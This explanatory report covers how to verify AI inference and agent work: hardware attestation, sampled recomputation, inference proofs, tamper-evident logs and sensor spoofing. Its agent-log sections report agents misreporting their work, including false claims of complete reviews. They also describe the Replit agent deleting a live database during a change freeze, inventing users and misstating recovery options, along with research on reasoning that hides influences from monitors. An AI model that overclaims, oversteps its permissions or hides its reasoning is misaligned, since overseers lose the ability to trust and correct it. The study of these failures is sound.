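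XCA's *Mior* (2026) needs no hardware device. A malicious hypervisor on an AMD server can use it to forge valid reports, so the exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it. Such flaws are usually easier to fix than weak memory encryption, which Intel says it cannot change on existing processors with an update. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel plans to phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids server chips and concentrate on TDX, but TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

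Several blockchain projects have responded by checking where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions. One uses evidence that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and the other uses a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. Both would help a customer whose AI provider rents its servers. If the provider owns the building, knowing the location doesn't help unless an outsider controls access to the machines.

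### Recomputing a random sample

An auditor with a copy of the model can check an answer without trusting any chip in the provider's building, by running the same input again on other hardware. Repeating everything would double the cost, so the auditor checks a random sample. If the provider has substituted a fraction q of its outputs and the auditor recomputes n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

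P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a provider substitutes 1% of outputs and a checker recomputes 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, if the provider substitutes a fraction q of outputs, about 3/q samples give a 95% chance, so catching a provider that substitutes one output in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so a large service needs only a small fraction of its outputs checked. But if the provider falsifies a single important answer among a million, 300 samples have only a 0.03% chance of including it. Customers would therefore need a way to request a check of a particular answer.

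The formula assumes that the provider can't prepare for the check. The provider should therefore publish a hash of every input and output before anyone chooses the sample. Otherwise, it could quietly correct the outputs chosen for checking. Customers should also be able to confirm that the hashes of their answers are on the published list, because an auditor can't sample what the provider left out.

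*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that depends on such checks. To train a language model, its developers used outputs generated on computers they did not control, rewarding the owners for valid batches and penalising them for invalid ones. Nobody knew in advance which outputs would be checked. If one output in 1,000 is checked, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 times what a cheat saves on each output. Checking in this system was also up to 100 times faster than generating, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass.

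### When honest computers disagree

Two computers that both run a model as claimed can still give different answers to the same prompt. They store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) is 1, but (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ is 0, because the computer rounds the first sum to 10⁸. A busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which changes the order. A tiny difference in the results can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always taking the most probable word, and got 80 different outputs.

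Engineers can remove most of the numerical variation between runs of the same AI computation by fixing the hardware, software and order of operations. But large providers use several kinds of GPU, so an auditor usually needs a test that tolerates small differences.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) have the provider store a compact fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before choosing a word. The auditor runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses smaller changes such as quantization. They also point out that a provider could write any text, run the real model over it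 and submit a perfect fingerprint, so the fingerprint shows that the model processed the text but not that the model wrote it.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, tests the choice of words. Many systems give each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, add random noise gᵢ, and pick the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If the provider and the auditor generate the noise from the same agreed seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and more than 98% of the time they do. When they differ, the auditor measures how far the provider's token falls short:

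δ = z(auditor's token) − z(provider's token)

Rounding errors change the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so the differences from an honest operator are small. A different model or seed produces larger differences. The auditor averages δ over many tokens.

The tests used three open models and allowed at most 1% false alarms. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from the promised 16-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about the length of a short answer. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision is a subtler saving, and detecting it usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest comparison group included different GPUs. A variant, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and detected the 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but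 like TOPLOC it doesn't check whether the model chose the words.

If an auditor checks 300 honest answers with a test that has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of substitution, and the auditor has to count alarms across many checks. In 300 checks, an honest provider would cause about 3 alarms, and one that substituted 1% of its answers would cause about 6, even if the test caught every substitution. Those figures are too close to support an accusation. In 3,000 checks they become 30 and 60, and an honest provider would rarely cause 60 alarms by chance.

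### Auditing a model that nobody else may see

All these methods require the auditor to have the weights and the full input, and Token-DiFR also needs the seed. Song objects that customers of a closed model have none of these. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security measures for AI services, only one of the methods it covers lets a customer check a provider's computation without the provider's help. That method compares samples of the service's answers with samples from the reference weights, and it detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. Customers of a closed model have no reference weights, so they can only test whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

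*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recomputing blocks of a closed model inside a trusted execution environment, which lets a client check the work without seeing the weights. The check then depends on the chip again. If the provider owns the machine, the client relies on hardware that the provider can attack. If the client owns it, the provider risks having its weights extracted with a $159 interposer. Keeping the machine at a neutral auditor's premises would avoid both problems if both sides trusted the auditor.

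### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to share the weights or trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights W without revealing them. For each answer, it proves that it knows weights W that match the commitment and satisfy y = F(W, x, r).

Checking a computation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. To check that A · B = C for matrices with n rows and n columns, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers, v, and test whether

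A · (B · v) = C · v

This check takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, which is about 1,400 times fewer for n = 4,096. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2³¹, a wrong C has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Proof systems apply related random checks to the whole model, and use cryptography to let the provider answer them without revealing the matrices. Proofs take so much computation because the provider has to prepare those answers.

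The cost has fallen quickly. Karvonen and colleagues quoted 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published systems at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, and another team released a system called Sable. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compares the two:

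| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens proved per second on one GPU | About 111 | About 44 |
| Size of a proof | About 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers by default | One token, the most probable next one | Every token, the random choices and the stopping point |
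| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and the proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Song puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times, though against a different baseline. Sable suits open models because its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve protects the weights but doesn't check random choices, and a provider could cut an answer short and still prove it. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

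Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because a proof needs arithmetic with one exact result. That version differs slightly from the model companies normally serve. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most probable token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, its versions of newer Qwen models score within two percentage points of the originals. A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number version, because an honest answer from the ordinary one may have no valid proof.

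Song's design, FlashProve-Next, is meant to avoid this by proving only random blocks of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, the same formula as before. But the blocks are chosen by a hash of the provider's own data rather than by an auditor, so a provider can keep changing the data until the choice is favourable. To withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups. A provider that falsifies half the blocks in one group then escapes detection with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, or about 2⁻⁴¹ over all 2⁶⁴ attempts. The default settings still let a provider falsify almost half of the computation in every answer. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving 6.6 times as much work.

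Proofs are too slow to attach to every answer, but an auditor could demand them for a random sample. If each proof took 50 times the computing of a normal answer, proving 300 answers out of a million would add 1.5% to the provider's computing. At Sable's price, 300 long requests would cost about $19. This looks like the best option for closed models once a proof system can hide the weights and cover whole answers, because the auditor wouldn't need the model or a trustworthy chip.

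Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. They could show that declared outputs came from a declared model, but a developer could still train another model on undeclared computers. Inspectors would need another way to find those computers, such as measuring a site's power use.

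A perfect proof also doesn't establish that x or y is true. If a provider gives the model a forged photograph, the model's description of it can still come with a valid proof. If the model writes that it tested a program and found no errors, the proof establishes only that the model wrote this, not that it ran any tests.

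## Logs that AI agents keep of their own work

When an AI agent finishes a job, it usually writes a report of what it did. A camera signs invented content only if it has a generative feature or a flaw, but an agent's language model generates everything the agent writes, and it produces true and false reports by the same process.

The reports also leave out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Some of this is expected in a summary, since few developers want to read about every file an agent opened. But reports from sessions that later needed human correction were no less complete than the rest, so readers can't tell from the level of detail that something went wrong.

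### One task, three kinds of record

Suppose a newspaper receives 200 signed photographs of a street protest. An editor asks an agent to validate each manifest, check with the issuing authority whether the certificate has been revoked, and enter the results in the newspaper's database. The agent validates all 200 manifests but checks for revocation on only 140. It then enters "not revoked" for every photograph and reports that it checked them all. One of the 60 it skipped has a certificate that the issuer revoked a month ago.

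The model's own account is one record of this task. Another comes from the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Systems outside the agent's control keep further records:

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The model | "All 200 photographs checked, none revoked" |
| Tool-call log | The harness | 200 validations, 140 revocation queries, 200 database entries |
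| Network log | The newspaper's internet gateway | 140 requests to revocation servers |
| Database log | The database server | 200 new rows, all marked "not revoked" |
| Bill | The company that runs the model | The number of model calls and the amount of text |

Comparing the report with the tool-call log reveals the 60 missing queries, and the network log confirms the gap. Checking the report against the database would mislead an editor, because the two agree perfectly. The database server correctly recorded that 200 rows arrived, but the agent supplied their contents. The bill contains no detail about photographs, but if the tool-call log had lost some of the model's calls, the bill could reveal the loss.

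### How often final reports are wrong

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models up to five review jobs each, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and ran each job 20 times. The files always fitted within the text the model could handle at once. Software then searched the transcript for lines that appeared in only one file, and credited the agent with reading a whole file if it had seen one such line.

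Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents improved coverage, but the reviews that were still incomplete were mostly just as misleading.

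These rates don't describe all agent work. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used small code repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most of the fourteen agent set-ups never reported success after taking the shortcut.

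Everyday use seems to lie somewhere in between. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. In one conversation, the agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment, so the edit did not solve the problem. The developer found out by restarting the server.

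Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after developers challenged them. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success. The team compared each claim with the work records and set aside 56 others that the records could not settle. This check matters because an agent may withdraw a true claim when a user is annoyed. Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

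An admission of failure appears to be more reliable than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents and compared their final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that acknowledged partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but the pattern can help reviewers decide which reports to check first.

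Training has not yet stopped AI agents from misreporting their own work. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI traced to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company reported reducing such claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet its later GPT-5.6 models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. In 93.6% of the incomplete runs, they misled the reader, either by what they claimed or by not saying that the review was incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents it delegates to without verifying them.

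### The Replit database

A case from July 2025 shows how little an agent's explanations add to the evidence. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The agent had also generated 4,000 fictional users, according to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025).

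The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the invented data as a cover-up, but this is a claim about motive, which database logs don't record. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. Many people took this reply as a confession. A model generates a confession the same way it generates a progress report, so the missing data and its successful restoration were better evidence.

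Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures did not depend on the agent becoming more truthful.

### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a harness can log that too. An editor might read it hoping to learn why the agent stopped after 140 queries.

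Researchers test such reasoning by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it. The researchers then calculate

faithfulness = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) applied the method to twelve open models and 498 questions, with hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion and a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from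 39.7% to 89.9%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new test, compared with 39% before, but this doesn't show that models improved. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers a second way raised the overall acknowledgement rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are what users see, so a log that keeps only the answers loses most of the acknowledgements.

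Planted hints are also unusual. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used none in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to answer no to both. In one pair of answers, it compared hemispheres in the first and dismissed that comparison as meaningless in the second.

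GPT-4o-mini was systematically inconsistent on about 13% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. Claude did best here despite having the lower score in Chen and colleagues' hint test. Written reasoning may be a good guide to ordinary answers but a poor guide to the improper influences an auditor most wants to find. It may also be getting less useful, since OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

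### Making a log tamper-evident

The harness's log is better evidence than the model's account, provided that nobody changes it afterwards. A hash chain makes changes visible. For each entry eᵢ, the software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Each hash therefore covers the entry and, through the previous hash, everything before it. If someone adds a revocation query that never took place at position 141, h₁₄₁ and every later hash will be different.

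A person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that keeps its audit log away from the agent's computer, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to an outside store that accepts only additions. A rewritten chain won't match the copy. Operators can also erase personal data from the permanent log without breaking the chain, because the chain covers hashes of the sensitive contents rather than the encrypted contents themselves.

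Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed a different problem, in which an attacker takes over the machine that keeps the log. Their approach uses forward-secure keys. The machine computes a tag for each entry with a secret key, derives the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the old key:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

Someone trustworthy keeps the first key, k₀, on another machine and can recompute the later keys from it. An attacker who breaks in at entry 500 finds k₅₀₀ but cannot reverse the hash to get k₄₉₉. The attacker can therefore forge entries from 500 onwards but cannot change earlier ones without detection. For an agent's log, this protects the record of what happened before a compromise, but it does not help if the harness was faulty from the start.

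Checking one entry in a hash chain can mean processing every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single hash, the root, covers everything. In a log of eight entries, the proof that entry 3 is present consists of the three hashes marked with a star:

```
                    root
                /          \
          h(1-4)            h(5-8)*
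         /      \
   h(1-2)*       h(3-4)
                /      \
              h(3)     h(4)*
```

The verifier hashes entry 3, combines the result with each starred hash in turn, and checks that this produces the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With a simple chain, linking the first entry to the latest hash would require the hashes of all the later entries, about 34 MB.

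Transparency logs publish the roots of such trees, and a similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged. A dishonest log operator could still show one tree to the newspaper and a different one to an auditor. Outside witnesses prevent this by signing each root only after checking that it extends the previous one. If the newspaper and the auditor accept only roots signed by a majority of the same group of witnesses, the operator would have to corrupt some of those witnesses to maintain two versions.

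### False from the start

All of these methods reveal later changes to a log, but none can reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it or one that the software never wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain to its log, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

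Zhao (2026) proves the general point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose an agent sends emails a and b with a person's approval and logs both. In a second scenario, it also sends email c without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both scenarios. If the verdict is that a person approved every email, it is wrong in the second scenario. Signatures don't change this, because the agent's side signs the same entries either way.

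Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model requested several, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The logs contained nothing false, but a reader could not tell from them that an exchange was missing.

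Logs need to be checked against another record, because careful reading alone is unreliable. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked people and AI models to spot the altered copies. The model that best told the two apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. Another model flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the untouched ones.

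### Logging outside the agent's reach

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log that the harness can't write to. A harness has to contact the model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded both. One program logs every message to and from the model, and another logs every process the computer starts and every file that changes. Software compares this second log with the harness's own. Anything that appears only in the second log is an omission, and anything that appears only in the harness's log is a fabrication or an alteration.

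They set the rules for one group of tests before making the recordings. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs, though it correctly found that some of SWE-agent's logs were missing exchanges. In a harder test, the harness reported to the model, and recorded in its own log, that a failed software test had passed. The message log contained the same false result, but the process log contained the test program's failure code, which exposed all 11 cases. In the newspaper's task, a message log would likewise preserve the false report word for word, and the editor would need the network log to learn that only 140 queries took place.

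None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Privacy is probably a larger obstacle than code or storage, since a complete copy of an agent's traffic includes every confidential document the agent reads, and somebody has to protect that copy. The code and storage requirements hardly explain the gap. Comparing the logs with an outside log took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format, and the outside log took up between one and three times as much space as the logs it checked.

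The outside log must also be kept by someone with no reason to falsify it. If the company under investigation runs both logs, it can change both. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls and found that they matched the outside log exactly, so such copies could be used to check the operator. This check works only while the provider keeps its copies and agrees to share them. The runs lasted no more than seven minutes, so the rate of false alarms over several days of agent work is unknown.

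### Signed receipts from tools

A tool can also sign a record of its own part in a task. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt contains the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and response. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor the company running it holds the signing key, so neither can forge a receipt.

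Many earlier proposals have the agent's own platform sign the receipts, so they have the same weakness as the harness's log. Figuera's design also handles stolen keys. A thief could backdate a receipt, so the owner relies on the time the transparency log accepted it.

The newspaper could use receipts without waiting for a new protocol, because revocation servers already sign their answers. If the editor had asked the agent to save all 200 signed answers, 60 would have been missing, and the agent could not have forged them. This check works because the editor knew how many receipts to expect. It would not reveal an unexpected action taken through a service that issues no receipts. A service that colluded with the agent's operator could also sign a false receipt.

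Services would have to pay for the extra work, while the benefit would go mostly to their customers' customers. Figuera concedes that no service currently has a reason to issue receipts. Large buyers could give services a reason by requiring receipts in contracts, starting with payments, emails and deletions, where a false report does the most damage.

### Comparing the records

Somebody still has to compare the records and decide what a mismatch means. Zhao works through an invented firm that promises that a person approves every external email. Zhao first turns the promise into a rule specific enough to test: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the file. The auditor then compares three logs:

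| Email | Agent's log | Permission server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Names a permission | A person approved it beforehand | Delivered | Followed the rule |
| B | Someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window | Complete, with no permission | Delivered | Broke the rule |
| C | Names no permission | Lost | Delivered | Undecidable |
| D | No entry, although the signed log verifies | No permission | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

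A person may have sent Email D from the agent's account, so it does not prove that the agent acted in secret. Giving the agent its own account would have settled the question. Reconciliation can disprove a claim more easily than it can confirm one. Email B alone disproves the firm's promise, but to confirm the promise, the auditor would need a match for every email and evidence that none could leave without passing through the gateway.

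It also has to be set up in advance, with every system recording a shared identifier for each action and the firm routing the agent's email through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. People asked to approve every email separately could start approving them out of habit, so Zhao prefers permissions that cover a defined batch.

AI can do some of the comparing. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the harness's log. It scored 93% on real reports, about 13 percentage points higher than asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. It would probably catch the newspaper agent's false report, because the tool-call log contains only 140 queries. If the harness had wrongly recorded 200 queries, the detector would have accepted the false claim.

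### Record-keeping under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

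The duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2027 for systems that are part of regulated products. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and one that checks photographs for a newspaper probably does not. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log or require a second record from outside the system, so a company could apparently comply by keeping only the harness's own log. Zhao notes that an international and a European standard on AI logging were close to approval in September 2026, and either could be more specific.

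## False scenes and injected signals: the sensor inputs machines act on

If one of an AI agent's tools is a camera pointed at a television, a log kept outside the agent's reach can record exactly what every tool returned and still be wrong about the world. In the toy camera example, this means the readings s are authentic, and the mistake is in what people or machines conclude from them about the scene w.

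### Photographing a screen

Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, tested whether people notice a recapture, which is a photograph of a screen or a print. They showed 43 adults 16 photographs each, half of real scenes and half of large televisions with the frame out of view. Although the participants knew that some pictures were recaptures, they judged only 50.15% correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

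Software can look for traces that a screen leaves, such as moiré, the ripples that appear where the screen's pixel grid overlaps the sensor's. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes an earlier method that caught more than 99% of recaptured images using only two measures of edge blur. But Liu and colleagues object that most such detectors must be trained on the exact display model, and a forger can use a newer television, a projector or a print.

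The Scoop system measures depth with the time-of-flight sensor found in some phones, which sends out infrared light and calculates distances from how long the light takes to return. Walls and floors are flat too, so flatness alone isn't suspicious, and Scoop also runs a neural network that estimates depth from the colour picture. If the picture shows a street on a television, the network estimates a depth of many metres while the sensor measures a flat panel. The viewer's software compares the two depth maps surface by surface and highlights mismatches in red.

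| Who or what judged | Recaptures caught | Genuine scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | About 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, with a coarser depth map | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |
| People, on the 16 photographs | 44% | 44% |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones. The paper gives the iPhone's false-positive rate as 0.02%, but the test set had only about 45 genuine scenes, so a single error would make the rate 2.2%. The published figure is probably the proportion 0.02 printed as a percentage. The paper also reports that people flagged 56.1% of the genuine photographs, which doesn't fit the overall score of 50.15%. The score does fit if people recognised 56.1% as genuine and flagged the rest.

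The first slip, between false-positive rates of 2.2% and 0.02%, makes a large practical difference. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 signed photographs are recaptures. Scoop would catch about 95 of them. At a rate of 2.2%, it would also flag about 2,200 genuine photographs, so only one warning in 24 would be correct. At 0.02%, it would flag only about 20 genuine photographs. Liu and colleagues present Scoop as an aid for viewers who make their own decisions, which is a more suitable use than automatic rejection if the higher rate applies.

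Scoop can't detect a doctored contract on a screen, because real contracts are also flat. It also doesn't cover screens more than about 8 metres away, or a life-size model with a convincing surface. The comparison took an average of 69 seconds on the iPhone's pictures, using unoptimised code.

Sony's check for a three-dimensional subject has the same limitation with flat documents. Sony gives no error rates, and as of December 2026 the check covers only still photographs. The company warns that its reports verify how a photograph was created but not whether it shows what somebody claims.

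### Showing each sensor something different

Scoop relies on the colour camera and the depth sensor recording the same scene. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, 2026) defeats it with an inexpensive optical filter that treats visible and infrared light differently. The camera recorded a fake portrait on a monitor, while the depth sensor measured a physical object of about the right shape, which could be made of cardboard. Scoop highlighted nothing, even across the 318 frames of a ten-second video of a generated person talking.

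As a defence, they propose measuring depth with the same sensor and visible light used for the picture. Many phone cameras already have dual-pixel sensors, in which the two halves of each pixel receive light from opposite sides of the lens. Software can estimate depth from the two slightly different views this produces. In their tests, the method detected every recapture and rejected no genuine picture. It should work best at close range, since the two views are only millimetres apart on a phone and the difference between them shrinks with distance.

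### Feeding false data to machines

A picture editor who doubts a photograph can call the photographer, but a car has to act on a camera image within a fraction of a second. In a magazine version of the Scoop study, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2026) warn that a recapture attack on a car's camera would pose an immediate physical danger, though they did not test one.

Online identity checks are probably a more common case. A bank may ask a new customer to film their face and turn their head. A virtual camera is a program that appears in a computer's list of webcams and supplies whatever video its user chooses, including a generated face that turns its head when asked. In 2022 Li and colleagues attacked commercial face-verification services with deepfakes and found that most of the services did not check for them.

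In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the sensor's data. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something false in front of a working sensor. Jake Moore of the company ESET demonstrated why facial recognition has to detect both at the RSAC 2026 security conference, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* (2026). In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) describe a presentation attack that uses near-infrared light against face login on Windows computers. They evaluated three commercial camera modules, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour they reported.

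Attackers can also inject false depth data. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) examines systems that check whether a user is at a particular place. The user's device sends visual landmarks with their three-dimensional positions, and the verifier is trained to accept viewpoints within 20 centimetres and 12 degrees of the expected one. An attacker can get a photograph of the place from social media or Street View, estimate the distances with a neural network, and submit the estimates as sensor measurements. The paper proposes training a second network to recognise forged depth, but the verifier has little data for this because it receives only the positions computed from the depth image, not the image itself.

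Other attacks use the physics of the sensor:

- **Accelerometers.** These chips measure how far a microscopic weight on springs moves, and sound at the right pitch moves it as well. In 2017 Trippel and colleagues tested 20 models from five manufacturers. They could distort the output of 75% and control the output of 65%. With a $5 speaker they added steps to the count of a Fitbit that was not going anywhere.
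- **Microphones.** A microphone can respond to light of varying brightness as if it were sound. In 2020 Sugawara and colleagues reported using lasers to give commands to voice assistants from up to 110 metres away. The affected products used assistants from Amazon, Apple and Google, among others.
- **Motion sensors.** Many security cameras wait for a sensor that detects changes in heat. A laser that warmed a tiny spot produced false motion alerts on all 15 wireless cameras in one set of tests, summarised by it4sec in *Hacking wireless security cameras with a laser*.
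- **Lidar.** A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, so a false echo creates a point where there is nothing. An error of 100 nanoseconds in the echo's arrival moves the point by 15 metres. In 2019 Cao and colleagues found that such points could make Baidu's driving software detect a non-existent obstacle about 75% of the time. In a simulated drive, the car braked from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second.
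- **Road-sign recognition.** Zimmer and two co-authors (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, caused misreadings of traffic signs with infrared patterns that people can't see. The equipment cost less than $50. They also built a detector for the patterns, with a score of up to 99% on F1, a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

A signature made inside the sensor would have very different effects on these cases:

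| False input | Where it enters | What a sensor's signature does |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual camera | Software, after the sensor | Exposes it |
| Generated depth | Software, after the sensor | Exposes it |
| Sound on an accelerometer | The sensor's moving parts | Certifies it |
| Laser on a microphone or motion sensor | The sensing element | Certifies it |
| False lidar echo | Light reaching the sensor | Certifies it |
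| Infrared pattern on a sign | Light reaching the sensor | Certifies it |
| Fake picture on a screen | Light reaching the sensor | Certifies it |

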